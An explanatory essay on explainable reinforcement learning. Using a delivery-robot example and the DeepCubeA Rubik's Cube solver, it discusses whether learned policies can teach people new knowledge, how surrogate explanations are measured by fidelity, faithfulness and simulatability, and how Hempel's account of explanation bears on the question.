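# Explainable reinforcement-learning agents: what they could teach science, and how well a learned policy can be made understandable to people

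## What a learned policy is and why it is hard to read

Explainable reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make programs that learn by trial and error understandable to people. Such a program, called an agent, learns to act, for example by playing a game, steering a robot or looking for a way through a puzzle. Agents now play chess and Go better than any human. But training usually produces a neural network, which is in effect a very long list of numbers with no explanation of what they mean. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace the recent interest in this problem to a 2017 programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and pick out 49 papers as representative. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250.

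### States, rewards and policies

A delivery robot carrying a parcel reaches a fork. It earns 20 points for delivering the parcel and loses 1 point for every step. The short route takes 4 steps, but the floor is slippery, and the robot slips with probability p. A slip loses it 10 points but does not prevent the delivery. A sign at the fork shows p. The long route takes 8 steps and is safe.

The *state* is the information the agent has about its situation at a given moment, here the robot's position and the number on the sign. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as stepping left or right. After each action the environment sends back a number called the *reward*, which is −1 for a step, −10 for a slip and +20 for the delivery. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. The long route always gives a return of 20 − 8 = 12.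 The short route gives 16 without a slip and 6 with one.

Because luck enters, the agent has to compare averages. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on. The letter Q stands for the value of taking one particular action in a state. At the fork, then, Q(long) = 12, and Q(short) = 16(1 − p) + 6p = 16 − 10p. With p = 0.1 the short route is worth 15 and wins. With p = 0.7 it is worth 9 and loses. The two are equal when 16 − 10p = 12, that is, at p = 0.4. (Many treatments also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that in tasks that always end one can set this factor to 1, which leaves the plain sum used here.)

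A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The best policy for the robot is to take the short route if p is below 0.4 and the long one if it is above. Nobody gives the robot this rule. In supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, a person supplies the right answer for every training example, but a reinforcement learner gets only rewards. The robot tries both routes under many different signs and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. A well-trained policy ends up switching routes at 0.4, although that number appears neither in the rewards nor on any particular sign.

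If the sign showed only whole percentages, the policy at the fork would fit in a table of 101 rows, and anyone could read down it to find where the action switches. Most interesting problems have far too many states for a table. *Deep reinforcement learning* instead uses a neural network, a function that takes a description of the state and outputs values or an action. The network has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes gradually. Unlike a table, it can give an answer for states that did not appear in training. But it has no rows to look up. The robot's network would switch at or near 0.4, but no single weight would hold that number.

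### DeepCubeA

The Rubik's Cube shows how hard it can be to read what an agent has learned. The cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> configurations, and reading a table of them at one row a second would take more than a trillion years. *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepCubeA, a solver built around a network. The network takes in the colours of the 54 stickers and outputs a single number, an estimate of how many quarter turns separate that configuration from the solved cube. If each turn earns a reward of −1, this distance is the configuration's value with its sign reversed.

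Plain trial and error would get nowhere here, since random turning practically never solves a cube and so never earns anything. The researchers worked backwards instead. They took a solved cube, scrambled it with between 1 and 30 random turns, and corrected the network's estimate for the result. Each configuration allows 12 turns. The training program tries all 12, lets the network estimate the distance from each of the configurations they lead to, takes the smallest estimate and adds 1 for the turn just made:

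J′(s) = min<sub>a</sub> [1 + J(A(s, a))]

J(s) is the current estimate for configuration s, A(s, a) is the configuration that turn a produces from s, and J′(s) is the corrected estimate that training pushes the network towards. The solved cube has distance 0 by definition, so the estimates become accurate first for cubes one turn away, then for cubes progressively further off. Training took 36 hours and used 10 billion examples.

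DeepCubeA chooses its moves by combining the network with a search program. The program scores every configuration it has reached by adding 0.6 times the turns made so far to the network's estimate of the turns still to go. It takes the 10,000 configurations with the lowest scores, tries every turn from each, scores the results, and repeats this until it reaches the solved cube. DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 thoroughly scrambled test cubes, in 21.5 turns on average, and found a shortest possible solution 60.3% of the time. It generated about 6.6 million configurations per cube. The policy is therefore the network and the search together, and explaining only the network would leave out a good part of how the moves are chosen.

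Later solvers make this clearer. In *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025) put DeepCubeA's network at about 14.7 million weights. Their own best system, which combines 26 networks, finds a shortest solution for 98.4% of the same test cubes. A much smaller system of theirs, a single network with about 340,000 weights, still does so for 90.4%, using a search that keeps almost 17 million candidates at every step. Someone trying to understand this system has less network to read but far more search to follow. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026), by contrast, reports a network that solves a whole test set of the smaller 2×2×2 cubes while keeping a single candidate per step, though it too comes without an explanation, like the search-heavy solver.

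### Why the solution teaches nobody

Anyone can try DeepCubeA on UC Irvine's web page *Solve the Rubik's Cube Using Deep Learning*. The visitor scrambles a cube on the screen, presses a button and gets a list of face turns that solves it. But Agostinelli (2021), the solver's first author, acknowledges in the essay *How explainable artificial intelligence can help humans innovate* that a person would have a hard time learning to solve the cube from the site.

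The list gives a fixed sequence of turns, with no conditions such as "if this corner sits here, do that", so it solves only one of the cube's 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> configurations. The methods people teach each other consist of a few general steps, such as forming a cross on one face and then placing the corners. They work from any starting point but take more moves. *Student Engagement in AI-Assisted Complex Problem Solving* (Vancore, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, 2025) reprints a comparison of three solutions to a single scramble. Undoing the scramble in reverse takes 19 moves, a layer-by-layer method takes 111, and a beginner's method, the only one of the three designed for someone who has never solved a cube, takes 216.

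Printing more of what DeepCubeA computes would not help a learner much. If the web page showed the network's estimate falling from 15 to 14 to 13 after successive turns, a learner would see that each turn helped but still not know how to find the next one. Printing the search would add millions of configurations, and printing the weights would add 14.7 million numbers. All of this would be correct, and the researchers have published their code, but a learner needs something short enough to remember that also applies to the next cube, and none of this output meets both requirements.

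People can find some regularities in the solutions afterwards. Agostinelli and colleagues counted every run of three consecutive turns in DeepCubeA's solutions and found that 13.1% had the form "do a, do b, undo a", which moves a few pieces while leaving others in place. The share was 9.2% in the solutions of a hand-built program that always finds a shortest path, so the pattern comes partly from the cube itself, and DeepCubeA uses it more often. In *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018) noticed that an earlier version of the solver often completed a 2×2×2 corner about halfway through and then paired up edges and corners, much as expert speed-solvers do. The people who spotted these patterns already knew the mathematics of the cube and the habits of speed-solvers. Knowing that a pattern is frequent also does not tell a beginner when to use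 it.

Pierre Baldi, the senior author of both papers, drew a different conclusion. DeepCubeA needs about 20 moves and the fastest humans about 50, and Verdict, a technology news site, quotes Baldi's "best guess" that the AI's form of reasoning is "completely different from a human's". The move counts are weak evidence for that. A short solution shows that a solver searches well, and the hand-built program also finds short solutions, using stored tables. If anything, the resemblance to speed-solvers in the 2018 paper suggests that the reasoning is partly similar. Outputs alone don't show how a solver reasons, so researchers developed methods for studying that. Agostinelli's group, for example, later combined DeepCubeA with a program that learns logical rules. The question also matters outside puzzles, because the same combination of learned distance and search is now used in work on chemical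 reactions and quantum computing (Agostinelli, 2026, *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions*).

### What a sequence of decisions adds

Many explanation methods were first developed for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs. Explaining a classifier usually means asking which parts of the input led to the answer. Milani and colleagues point out that much work on agents copies this approach, treating the state as the input and the action as the category. This is partly right, since the agent's decision at the fork does depend on the number on the sign. But it leaves out three features of sequential problems.

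The robot loses 1 point for its first step whichever way it turns, so the immediate reward gives no reason to prefer one route. The reason depends on whether the robot slips or delivers the parcel several steps later. This delay also makes training difficult. When a run ends badly, the learner has no direct indication of which earlier choices were to blame. This is called the credit-assignment problem, and *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) treats it as the central difficulty of reinforcement learning.

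A decision also depends on what the agent will do later. The long route is worth 12 only if the robot walks it without detours. Suppose training went slightly wrong, and the robot wastes 5 steps whenever it takes the long route. That route is now worth 7, and the short one is better as long as 16 − 10p exceeds 7. The right switching point for this robot therefore moves from 0.4 to 0.9, even though nothing at the fork has changed. Someone who studied only the fork and the sign would see the robot accept an 80% chance of slipping and might call it reckless, because they would not know about the steps it wastes on the long route.

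An agent's actions also affect which states it meets next, whereas a classifier's label for one photograph does not change the next photograph. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes how this keeps shifting the data an agent learns from, in a way that ordinary supervised methods cannot handle. It also limits explanations based on recorded behaviour. Once the robot has learned to avoid the short route when the sign reads more than 0.4, recordings of its behaviour contain no trips along that route with such a reading. An explanation built from those recordings has no evidence about what the robot would do if somebody set it down halfway along the route under those conditions.

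### Two distinctions

Researchers sort explanation methods in many ways, and Saulières finds no agreed scheme. Two distinctions recur all the same, and *TREX* (2026) uses both.

One difference between methods is when the explanation comes about. A policy may be readable by design, meaning that its makers restrict it from the start to a form people can follow, such as a short program or a small decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in an action. For the robot, the single question "is p below 0.4?" would be enough. Alternatively, the makers train a network for performance and explain it afterwards, or *post hoc*, as with DeepCubeA. One common post-hoc method trains a readable decision tree to imitate the network. However, the tree is separate from the network, and it can pick the same actions without correctly describing how the network produces them.

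The other distinction is how much the explanation covers. A *local* explanation accounts for one decision. For example, with p at 0.7, the robot took the long route because it was worth 12 and the short one was worth 9. A *global* explanation describes the whole policy, which for the robot is that it switches routes at p = 0.4. Saulières adds a middle case, the explanation of a particular sequence of actions. The local explanation of the robot's choice is true and gives the reason for it, but a person who heard only that would have to redo the arithmetic to know what to do at p = 0.5, and nobody can do the arithmetic for the cube by hand.

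## The argument that an AI able to explain itself can teach people new facts

A program that predicts the shapes of folded proteins is useful to biologists. In the 2021 essay, Agostinelli argues that a program that also gave them new rules of biology would be much more useful. Agostinelli expects AI systems that can explain themselves to discover new facts and teach them to people. DeepCubeA cannot do this, so Agostinelli's group proposed that a person and the program work out a solution together.

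### A plan that goes back and forth

The person first drafts a step-by-step plan from intuition, such as solving the cross and then the corners. The program reports which steps are possible and suggests changes. An impossible step might be to flip a single edge piece and leave everything else in place. The person revises the plan, and the two repeat this until the plan solves the problem. By 2021 the group's program could already reject a person's plan for the cube if it did not work and find alternatives. Agostinelli hoped to extend the method to other pathfinding problems, such as chemical synthesis and theorem proving, which require finding a series of steps from a starting point to a goal.

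The result is readable because the person chose the steps, but this also means it does not explain DeepCubeA. Nothing in the exchange describes how the network and the search find their own solutions. The person learns which intermediate goals for the cube are within reach and in what order, which may be all a beginner wants. Whether anyone learns a *new* fact depends on how far the program's suggestions go beyond the person's draft, and the essay reports no suggestion that surprised an expert.

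Progress since then has been modest. In *Explainable Pathfinding for Inscrutable Planners with Inductive Logic Programming*, Agostinelli, Panta and colleagues (2022) showed how to turn a planner's solutions into rules, using a 27-state version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. They discussed the cube only as an extension. In *Inductive Logic Programming for Heuristic Search*, Panta, Khandelwal and colleagues, members of the same group, still call it "cumbersome" to extract new knowledge from what a network has learned.

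Agostinelli does not set the argument out step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. Agents find solutions that people lack.
2. Their success rests partly on general knowledge, and not only on computing power.
3. People can grasp that knowledge if it comes in a suitable form.
4. Grasping it gives people something that the solutions alone do not, such as a way to tackle new problems, catch errors or ask new questions.

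### Do agents find solutions that people lack?

The cube is a poor example of AI teaching people new facts, because people have known how to solve it for decades. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, raise a similar doubt about many demonstrations of AI in science. Programs have rediscovered the sun-centred model of the solar system and the equations of motion of mechanical systems. But the people who built these programs knew what they were looking for and may have unintentionally helped, for instance by how they represented the data, so their success doesn't guarantee that such programs can find unknown laws.

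Better examples show that agents do find solutions that people lack. The physicist Mario Krenn writes programs that design experiments. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that these programs found set-ups that no human physicist could find, including some for producing complex quantum entanglement, and that laboratories have since built many of the designs. AI systems have also proved mathematical conjectures that people had been unable to prove.

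Not all of these systems are reinforcement learners. AlphaFold, the best-known protein program, learned from known protein structures rather than from rewards. The argument applies to both kinds because it requires only a system that performs well for reasons nobody can identify by inspecting it.

### Knowledge or calculation?

DeepCubeA generates about 6.6 million configurations per cube, so a sceptic could say that it solves the cube by calculation alone. If that were true, people would have nothing to learn from it.

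Each configuration of the cube allows 12 turns, so there are 12<sup>6</sup>, or about 3 million, sequences of six turns and about 36 million of seven. Without the network, a search of the same size could cover everything within six turns of the scrambled cube, but not everything within seven. DeepCubeA's solutions average 21.5 turns, so the network must be steering the search. The network also cannot have memorised the cube. It trained on 10 billion examples, at most one in every 4 billion configurations, so its estimates for the others must come from regularities that many configurations share.

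Chess offers similar evidence. *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2024) quotes former world champion Garry Kasparov on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. Kasparov credited it with a "superior understanding" because it beat the leading conventional program while calculating far fewer positions per second.

A regularity is not necessarily an idea, though. Mengaldo puts "principles" in quotation marks when writing about machines, and uses the word to mean patterns in data that carry over to new cases. DeepCubeA's network may combine thousands of small cues, none of which means anything by itself. Krenn and Champion are more confident that people can learn from machines, and hold that whenever a machine answers a question that people cannot, the solution "must contain new ideas and tricks that humans can learn from". This is too strong, because almost nobody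 could find one of DeepCubeA's lists of turns unaided, yet none of those lists helps anyone solve a cube scrambled differently.

### Can people grasp it?

Krenn and colleagues take their definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations. For example, someone who understands why the delivery robot at the fork switches routes at p = 0.4 can see that a heavier penalty for slipping would make it switch at a lower p. They don't need to calculate the exact figure, which is 0.2 for a penalty of 20 points.

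Some policies may have no description short enough for this. The sign at the fork has 101 possible readings, so there are 2<sup>101</sup> possible tables that assign a route to each reading. Fewer than 2<sup>21</sup> descriptions are 20 bits long or shorter, so almost none of those tables has a description that short. The robot's best policy is an exception because the value of the short route falls steadily as p rises. Most problems that people care about have some structure of this kind, but nobody can say in advance how much. A short description can also be impractical. "Try every sequence of turns, shortest first, until the cube is solved" describes a perfect solver, but no person could carry it out.

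In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022) doubts that people will be able to follow machines for long. His example is the top quark, an unstable particle that physicists identify from the particles it decays into. The traditional method looks for specific evidence, such as signs of another particle, the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated data does significantly better. Researchers can extract a few simple measurable quantities from the network, but according to Schwartz the network always does better than those quantities alone, and its power comes from this margin. He expects the margin to grow and compares explaining a machine's knowledge to people with teaching "calculus to a cat".

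The evidence for that forecast is mostly about size. Schwartz estimates that the number of adjustable weights in language models was growing tenfold a year, whereas the brains of humans and their ancestors took 10 million years to triple in size. But a network's size is weak evidence of how simply someone could describe what it does. People can also learn something worthwhile from a machine without matching its performance. For example, the beginner's method for the cube is worth knowing even though it takes far more moves than necessary.

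The top-quark example raises a more awkward problem, because if the part people can interpret is evidence for the W boson, they already knew it, and everything new is in the part they cannot interpret. Answering this objection requires a case in which people learned something new from a machine's solution and could use it themselves.

Krenn and Champion describe an example from quantum optics. Understanding a computer-designed experiment usually took them weeks. De Regt's work led Krenn's group to Theseus, an algorithm introduced in 2021. It represents a quantum optics experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and removes every part that the solution does not need. Physicists can usually understand what remains immediately. In one case, the algorithm found a way to produce a certain kind of entanglement between qubits, the two-level units of quantum computing. The researchers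 recognised the structure that made it work and extended it to systems with more than two levels.

This is good evidence that people can sometimes understand what a machine has found and build on it. It is less encouraging for understanding DeepCubeA, because Theseus works from the start with a readable graph that can be pruned, and DeepCubeA's network has no such graph.

### What do people gain beyond the solutions?

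*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025) argues that basic science must keep human understanding as a core goal, though it accepts that accurate prediction might be enough for engineering. This is a judgement about the purpose of science, and people who only want a practical result, such as a better battery, may not share it.

Krenn and colleagues give a more practical reason. If an AI system discovered the best battery material so far, the material could transform the industry, but they would not count the discovery as understanding unless chemists could apply the underlying principle elsewhere without the computer. In 2022, they put AlphaFold in the same category, as an oracle that predicts well but does not directly give scientists new understanding.

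The objection that people can learn from outputs alone is harder to answer. Go players, for example, improved after studying the moves of AI programs. Krenn and colleagues distinguish three roles that AI and other advanced computing can play in scientific understanding, two of which require no explanation from the machine.

A computer acts as a *computational microscope* when it provides information that experiments cannot yet supply. For example, simulations of the coronavirus that causes COVID-19 revealed previously unknown functions of the sugar molecules on its spike protein, which changed how biologists thought about such sugars in general.

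A computer acts as a *source of inspiration* when it produces something unexpected and people work out why. A computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH<sub>2</sub> and NH<sub>4</sub>, where researchers had expected a dense arrangement of ordinary NH<sub>3</sub> molecules. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from the chemistry of acids and bases. Scientists can now apply the principle to other materials under pressure without running a simulation.

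An *agent of understanding* would make the generalisation itself and apply it to new problems. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues found no example of one in the literature or in the accounts they collected from dozens of scientists.

The first two roles show that people can learn from an AI system that does not explain itself. The theorist David Srolovitz came to a similar view in *A panel discussion on AI for science* (2024). He used to think of AI as "anti-scientific" because it gave answers without understanding, but now sees a large stock of trustworthy answers as a source of hints for theory. These points weaken Agostinelli's case but do not refute it. In the ammonia example, experts had to notice the odd result, and they already knew the concept that explained it. An explanation from the machine would matter most where experts know of no such concept, or where the pattern involves too many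 variables for anyone to notice.

Krenn and colleagues also propose a test for the third role. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher has understood the theory. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, would not accept that conclusion for pragmatic understanding, which AI can promote in people but, in Stuart's view, cannot have. This disagreement hardly affects Agostinelli's argument, which is about what the student gains. It matters more that Krenn and colleagues expressly set aside whether the machine's explanation is true, so a teacher could pass the test by teaching a coherent mistake.

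### Comparing the machine's view with the scientist's

Mengaldo, an engineer, wants to make explanation a regular part of the scientific method. Like a successful hypothesis, the patterns that a trained network learns hold for new observations, but researchers usually use the network's predictions and ignore the patterns. Mengaldo proposes to recover what the article calls the *machine view*, the data that were important to the network's result, and compare it with the *human view*, the existing knowledge of the field. Agreement between the two supports the result, which is useful in medicine, for example. If they differ, scientists can investigate why those data mattered.

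The article sketches how this could work with heart recordings. Researchers train a network to tell two conditions apart and check that it does better than existing methods. They then compute which parts of each recording most affected the network's answer, a result called the machine view, and cardiologists try to explain it. A part that no textbook mentions could be a discovery or a mistake, so Mengaldo requires the machine view to be accurate, reproducible, and possible for specialists to relate to what they know. The approach assumes that the network has learned real causes. If it relies on chance correlations, scientists could waste years explaining them.

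Mengaldo offers the heart example as an illustration and reports no discovery from it. The proposal's main strength is that explanations only have to suggest hypotheses, which experiments can then test. Its limits are clearest for policies. For the robot at the fork, a correct machine view would highlight the number on the sign, but it would not give the switching point of 0.4 or show the steps that come later. Mengaldo acknowledges that knowing *which* data a machine used gives only a glimpse of *how* it used them.

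### Can an opaque model yield understanding?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan questions whether people need to see inside a model at all. She begins with a simple model by Thomas Schelling, in which two kinds of coins lie on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin will stay where it is if just 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. People can learn from this model without following individual coins or knowing what programming language the simulation uses. But without evidence that real people move for this reason, the model only shows how segregation *could* arise. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence *link uncertainty* and argues that it prevents understanding more than opacity does.

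Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them understand which moles need attention. Another, Deep Patient, was trained on the records of more than 700,000 people and predicts a range of illnesses, but it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected that the frequency of routine diabetes tests was of little use in predicting who would fall ill. Sullivan thinks this suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so it offers hypotheses about disease but not yet explanations. The third network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. With five pictures of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory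 about hormones before birth, although the network also responded to grooming and to how people posed. Sullivan concludes that the network gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

Other philosophers object that opacity and link uncertainty are not separate problems, because finding out whether a network responds to facial structure or to grooming requires examining the network to see which features it uses.

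The objection is convincing for learned policies. The badly trained robot wastes 5 steps on the long route and so switches at p = 0.9. If a researcher assumed that it acts optimally and used its switching point to estimate the penalty for a slip, setting 16 − 0.9c equal to 12 would give a penalty c of about 4.4 points, when the true penalty is 10. The error comes from the robot's later behaviour, and the researcher could discover it only by studying the policy. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, partly agrees, arguing that the greater the risk from mistakes, the more transparent a model must be. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving its cause.

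A neural network's opacity does less harm when people use it only to find ideas that they then test by other means. Philosophers of science have long distinguished discovering a claim from justifying it. A mathematical proof is no weaker because a network pointed to the theorem. Earthquake researchers used a network this way to study where aftershocks occur. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, all measures of stress in the ground, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant. The network produced no explanation and the researchers did not interpret its weights, but its forecasts led them to a short physical description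 that they could test without it.

### Feeling that one understands

An explanation can also make people overestimate what they know. Messeri and Crockett (2024) review experiments on this in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. People who heard that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, though they had learned nothing about it. People who looked up explanations online mistook access to information for their own knowledge. In other experiments, people preferred simple, broad and numerical explanations, which can feel satisfying without improving understanding.

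Messeri and Crockett, an anthropologist and a psychologist, fear that science could come to "produce more but understand less". One error they describe is the prediction–explanation fallacy, in which a scientist mistakes an accurate model for a description of what produces the data. Another is the illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists who rely on AI tools may believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those the tools can handle. Agostinelli's exchange could create this illusion, since the program can give feedback only on plans whose steps it can check.

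Most of the evidence they review concerns human experts, search engines and AI assistance in general, so it is only indirectly relevant to explanations of a learned policy. It does give a reason to distrust people's own reports that an explanation helped them. It is safer to take the explanation away and test them on a problem they have not seen. The AI researcher Donald Michie took this approach when he proposed the standard of "ultra-strong" machine learning, which requires a system's explanations to measurably improve people's own performance.

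## Explaining a policy and predicting it

Suppose the delivery robot's log covers only trips on which the sign at the fork read 0.3 or less, and the robot took the short route each time. The rule "always take the short route" matches the log perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the robot took that route on any of the trips. It also fails when the sign reads 0.5, because the robot then takes the long route.

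Another possible explanation is that the robot weighs the steps saved against the risk of slipping. The short route saves 4 steps, which are worth 4 points, and a slip loses 10, so the expected loss from slipping is 10p. This is 3 points when p is 0.3, less than the 4 points saved, but 5 points when p is 0.5. Someone who knows this can predict that the robot will switch routes if p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, even though it never does so in the log.

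### Fidelity, faithfulness and simulatability

The rule "always take the short route" is a very small *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates a policy. Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its *fidelity*, the share of states in which it picks the same action as the policy:

F = (1/|S|) Σ<sub>s∈S</sub> 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, π̂(s) is the surrogate's action, S is the set of states compared, and |S| is the number of states in S. The square bracket equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise.

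The result depends heavily on the choice of S. If the sign shows whole percentages, the rule matches the robot on all 31 readings from 0 to 0.3. Over all 101 readings its fidelity is only 40%, because the robot takes the short route only for the 40 readings below 0.4. (At exactly 0.4 the routes tie, and this robot takes the long one.) Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) report an extreme case of this in *ReShap*. They fitted decision trees and two kinds of regression to agents that play video games, using states from the agents' own play. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents chose the same action throughout, so every surrogate matched it trivially, and the researchers drew no conclusions from it.

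Fidelity also counts every state equally, although some decisions matter far more than others. With p at 0.7, the robot makes 8 decisions along the long route. A surrogate could agree with 7 of them, a fidelity of 87.5%, and still turn the wrong way at the fork, which would cut the expected return from 12 to 9. In a game about landing a spacecraft, Qian and colleagues found that a decision tree matched one agent in 78.0% of states but achieved only 45.6% of the agent's return. Logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs, matched the agent in 73.0% of states and achieved 198.4% of its return. The researchers therefore treat return as their main measure. That makes sense for someone who wants a good pilot, but a surrogate with almost twice the agent's return may not describe how the agent flies.

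*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what produces the policy's decisions. If a warning lamp beside the fork lit up whenever the sign read 0.4 or more, the rule "take the long route when the lamp is lit" would have a fidelity of 100% over all 101 readings. But the robot has no sensor for the lamp, so the lamp doesn't affect its decisions. If somebody switched the lamp on by hand while the sign read 0.1, the robot would still take the short route.

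Many researchers use "faithfulness" and "fidelity" interchangeably. According to the review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), both usually refer to how well an explanation captures a model's true behaviour. When an explanation can produce outputs, the review defines its faithfulness as how closely they match the model's, which is what fidelity means here. For explanations that list important inputs, researchers test faithfulness by changing the inputs and observing the model's output. Some tests look for important inputs missing from the list, and others for listed inputs that make no difference, such as the lamp.

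*Simulatability* is how well a person who has been given an explanation can predict the policy's actions in states they have not seen. Measuring it requires people, and the result depends on what their answers are compared with. Qian and colleagues showed 50 people situations from Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, and asked which action the tree would choose. They marked the answers against the tree rather than the network it imitates, so they tested whether people could read the tree, not whether they could predict the network. For example, someone could apply the rule "always take the short route" without a mistake and still be wrong about what the robot does at p = 0.5.

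The three measures come apart when applied to different accounts of the robot:

| Account | Fidelity on the log | Fidelity over all readings | Faithful? | Can a person predict the robot with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always take the short route" | 100% | 40% | No | Only below 0.4 |
| "Take the long route when the lamp is lit" | 100% | 100% | No | Yes, while the lamp works |
| A printout of all the network's weights | 100% | 100% | Yes | No |
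| "It weighs 4 steps saved against a 10-point slip" | 100% | 100% | Only if the network computes this | Yes |

### Four questions about an agent

People who ask for an explanation of an agent may want to know different things.

Any surrogate model that correctly predicts the agent's action in its current state can answer the question "What will the agent do next?"

The log tells us almost nothing about what the robot is trying to achieve. If the robot lost c points for each slip, the short route would be worth 16 − cp, and the robot would prefer it at p = 0.3 for any c below about 13.3. The same trips could therefore come from a robot that tries to avoid slips or from one that loses nothing by slipping. Knowing the whole policy would rule out some possible rewards but not identify the right ones, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Few researchers work on this question.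 *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled three surveys of the field and counted 192 papers on explaining whole policies, 105 on explaining single actions and only 3 on what the agent is optimising.

Predicting a choice does not show what in the state or the network produced it, because the lamp predicts the robot's route as well as the sign does. The right answer also depends on which alternative the questioner has in mind. Rachum and colleagues draw on research in philosophy and psychology which found that people rarely ask just "why P?" but instead ask "why P rather than Q?", often without mentioning Q. If someone asks why the robot took the long route rather than the short one, the answer is that the sign showed 0.7. If they want to know why it didn't wait at the fork, the number on the sign is irrelevant, and the answer is that the robot loses points by waiting and delivers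 nothing.

Prediction can partly answer the question of what the robot would have done otherwise. A surrogate can show what the robot would have done under a different sign, if somebody has checked the surrogate's accuracy there. But a surrogate whose only input is the sign can't show the effect of other changes, such as a higher penalty for slipping. Raising the penalty to 20 points moves the best switching point to 0.2, but a robot whose training is over would still take the short route at 0.3. Only a robot trained under the new penalty would switch earlier. Anyone asking what would have happened "otherwise" therefore has to specify whether they mean a different situation, a different network or different training.

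Rachum and colleagues argue that all of this still misses something, because people often want an explanation of a pattern. Their example is a music service that plays the same song in response to 10% of requests. No single choice of the song looks wrong, so explaining one choice would not help. They propose describing a pattern with a function that assigns each policy a number, which is higher when the policy shows the pattern more strongly. For the robot, the function could measure recklessness as the average probability of taking the short route across all signs above 0.4. The engineers could then ask why the number is high. The paper defines the problem and discusses how to adapt three existing methods to it, but does not implement any of them.

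### Hempel, the flagpole and Woodward

Philosophers of science were arguing about explanation and prediction long before learned policies existed. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. For example, when someone puts a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury first drops and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury. The mercury then warms and expands more than the glass does. The drop and the rise follow from the laws of heat conduction and thermal expansion, together with the facts about the thermometer and the water.

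Someone who had made the same argument beforehand could have predicted both movements. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and that the difference between them "is of a pragmatic character". People explain an event once they know it has happened and predict it before then. On this view, people could use a law such as "the robot takes the route with the higher expected return" both to explain the robot's choice and to predict it.

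In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel later split this thesis in two. He still defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles, are a difficult case for the second claim. A doctor who sees them can predict the fever, but the spots do not cause it. A record of many coin tosses, like the robot's log, may be a good basis for predicting what comes next, such as the share of heads in the next thousand tosses, but does not explain it.

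Hempel did not regard the spots as a decisive counterexample. He suggested that a doctor might be able to produce them by injecting a little virus into the cheek, without causing the full illness. Then "the spots are always followed by measles" would not be a law, so his account would not count the spots as explaining the measles. His reply depends on what would happen if someone produced the spots on purpose, an idea that later became central to theories of explanation.

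The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* includes a harder counterexample, about a flagpole and its shadow, among the standard ones. With the sun 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. Using the laws of light, one can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Both calculations satisfy Hempel's conditions, but only the first explains its result. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that this is because the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round. Similarly, someone who sees the robot turn onto the long route can work out that the sign reads at least 0.4, but the turn does not explain the sign's reading.

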